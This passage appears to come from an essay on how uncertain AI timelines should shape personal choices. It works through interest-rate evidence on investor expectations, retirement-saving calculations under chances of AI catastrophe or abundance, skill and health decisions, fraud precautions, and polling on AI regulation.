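The interest-rate test is much better at detecting an expectation of explosive growth than a moderate risk of death. LEAP's 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the real rate, even if the catastrophe killed everyone, and many other things move rates by more than that. Evan Hubinger's estimate of at least 10% within a decade would add about one point. Low rates are evidence that investors didn't expect AI to transform the economy soon, but not that they thought the danger was negligible.

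Later research examined how interest rates move when companies release new AI models, and at first the results seemed to show that investors were unimpressed. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reports that long-term US bond yields fell around major releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple economic model, this implies that investors lowered their growth forecasts, the probability they gave to extreme outcomes, or both.

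The newer version of the same study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), covers 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and reaches a different conclusion. Yields again fell, but mostly around releases that counted as good news about AI progress, based on a crowdsourced forecast. Andrews and Farboodi now think investors may be taking transformative AI seriously. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung and Paron, also questions whether falling yields mean pessimism about growth. The type of model seems to matter too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields move in opposite directions after releases of open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones, so an average of the two could hide much of the reaction.

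Yields could fall on good news about AI because people save more when the future is uncertain. A programmer who thinks AI might double her income or eliminate it has a strong reason to save. Another objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that faster growth needn't raise rates, because the effect depends on the kind of growth. People would have less reason to save if growth mostly meant more of today's goods, but they might save more if it meant an expensive new treatment for ageing.

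These objections make the test hard to interpret, because investors who expect transformative AI could push rates in either direction. The early results do suggest that few investors were confident of explosive growth, but they don't show whether investors were right.

### Saving for a retirement that may not come

The interest-rate argument assumes that people who expect doom or abundance will save less. The reduction is smaller than many people would guess, because their savings still matter if they are wrong.

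Suppose a 37-year-old takes home $40,000 a year. She will work until 67 and then live for 20 years on her savings and a public pension of $15,000 a year. Her savings only keep up with inflation, which leaves investment choices out of the example. If she saves $10,000 a year, she can spend $30,000 a year both before and after she retires.

Now suppose she gives a 20% chance that her savings will never matter, because AI will have killed everyone or made everyone rich. A dollar saved for retirement is then worth 20% less to her. But the less she saves, the poorer she will be in the other 80% of cases, and the more each extra dollar would help her. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to a person who spends twice as much. Then her yearly spending in retirement should be √0.8, or about 89%, of her yearly spending while working.

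| Chance that savings won't matter | Best yearly saving | Yearly spending while working | Yearly spending in retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 20% | $8,700 | $31,300 | $28,000 |
| 50% | $6,000 | $34,000 | $24,000 |
| 80% | $1,500 | $38,500 | $17,200 |

The 20% chance that savings won't matter lowers the best amount for her to save by 13%. She would have to be about 86% sure of that outcome before it made sense to save nothing. The result depends on how much she minds being poor in old age. The calculation assumes that a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who spends twice as much. If it were worth half as much, the same 20% chance would cut her saving by 26%, to $7,400.

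AI could also make her savings more valuable, for example if she loses her job to it at 55. Suppose there is a 20% chance that her savings won't matter, a 20% chance that each saved dollar will be worth twice as much as usual, and a 60% chance that nothing unusual happens. The average value of a saved dollar is then 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1, the same as usual, so the best amount for her to save is again $10,000.

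A short pause in saving is fairly cheap, but a long one is not. If she saves nothing for five years and then realises that she was wrong, she can still spend about $28,900 a year for the rest of her life. After fifteen years without saving, she can spend $25,700 a year, or less if she also missed out on employer contributions. Borrowing heavily in the belief that she will never have to repay is much riskier, since she could lose her home if AI arrives later than she expected.

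### Decisions that don't depend on the date

People can test any plan by asking whether they would regret it if their date for AGI were wrong by thirty years. They would regret emptying a pension, but keeping a few months' expenses in reserve would still be useful because people also lose jobs to recessions and illness.

Whether to invest in new skills can depend on which AGI forecast is right. Suppose a four-year degree costs a student $30,000 a year in fees and lost wages, then raises her pay by $15,000 a year. If she starts in 2027, she will have recovered the cost by the end of 2038. The chance that AGI will have arrived by then is about 18% under the LEAP experts' forecast and 90% under the short timeline used earlier for life expectancy. In purely financial terms, the degree is a good investment under the first forecast and probably a poor one under the second, though it might keep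 some of its value for a time after AGI arrives.

Leaving university is also risky, since AI may be able to do the job she takes instead. A short course that pays for itself within a year is much less risky. So is learning to use AI well in work she already knows, even if the particular programs soon change. Physical skills may keep their value longer than office skills, but retraining as an electrician takes years and makes sense mainly for someone who would like the work anyway.

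Looking after one's health is worthwhile however soon AI surpasses human intelligence, and for older people it can remove as much risk of death as AI adds. A 70-year-old American has about a 2% chance of dying in a given year. Cutting that by a tenth, which most smokers could do by quitting, removes 0.2 percentage points. That is about the same as the yearly risk from AI if it has a 5% chance of killing everyone by 2050. For a 30-year-old, cutting ordinary risks by a tenth would remove only about 0.015 points, but good health still improves their chance of living to benefit from new treatments, whether AI or ordinary research produces them.

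Precautions against fraud are easy to take and useful now. Today's AI can already imitate a relative's voice, and LEAP's experts expect losses to keep rising. People who get an urgent call asking for money are safest hanging up and ringing the person or bank on a number they already have. Families can agree on a password for emergencies. Two-step login makes a stolen password less useful, and some banks will delay large transfers on request. These precautions also work against human fraudsters, and their value doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

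### Political action

No household can protect itself from a catastrophe that kills everyone, so people who want to lower that risk have to act together. Most people polled already support limits on AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). More than half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI at all (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

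But only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, so a candidate may lose very little by disagreeing with the majority. Writing to a representative or joining a campaign shows that the issue matters to someone in a way that answering a poll doesn't. The Argument's analysts think a crisis may finally make AI a priority for voters. Their poll gives this some support, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most exposure to AI.

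Some policies, such as independent testing and better defences against pandemics, are useful on any timeline. A long halt to AI development is more of a gamble, especially for people who are already old or ill.

Political action makes little sense purely as self-protection. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100,000 campaigners together lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 1,000. Each campaigner's share of the work then lowers her own risk of death by one in 100 million, which she could match by driving slightly less. But it also lowers everyone else's risk by the same amount, so across the 8.2 billion people alive today it saves 82 lives on average.
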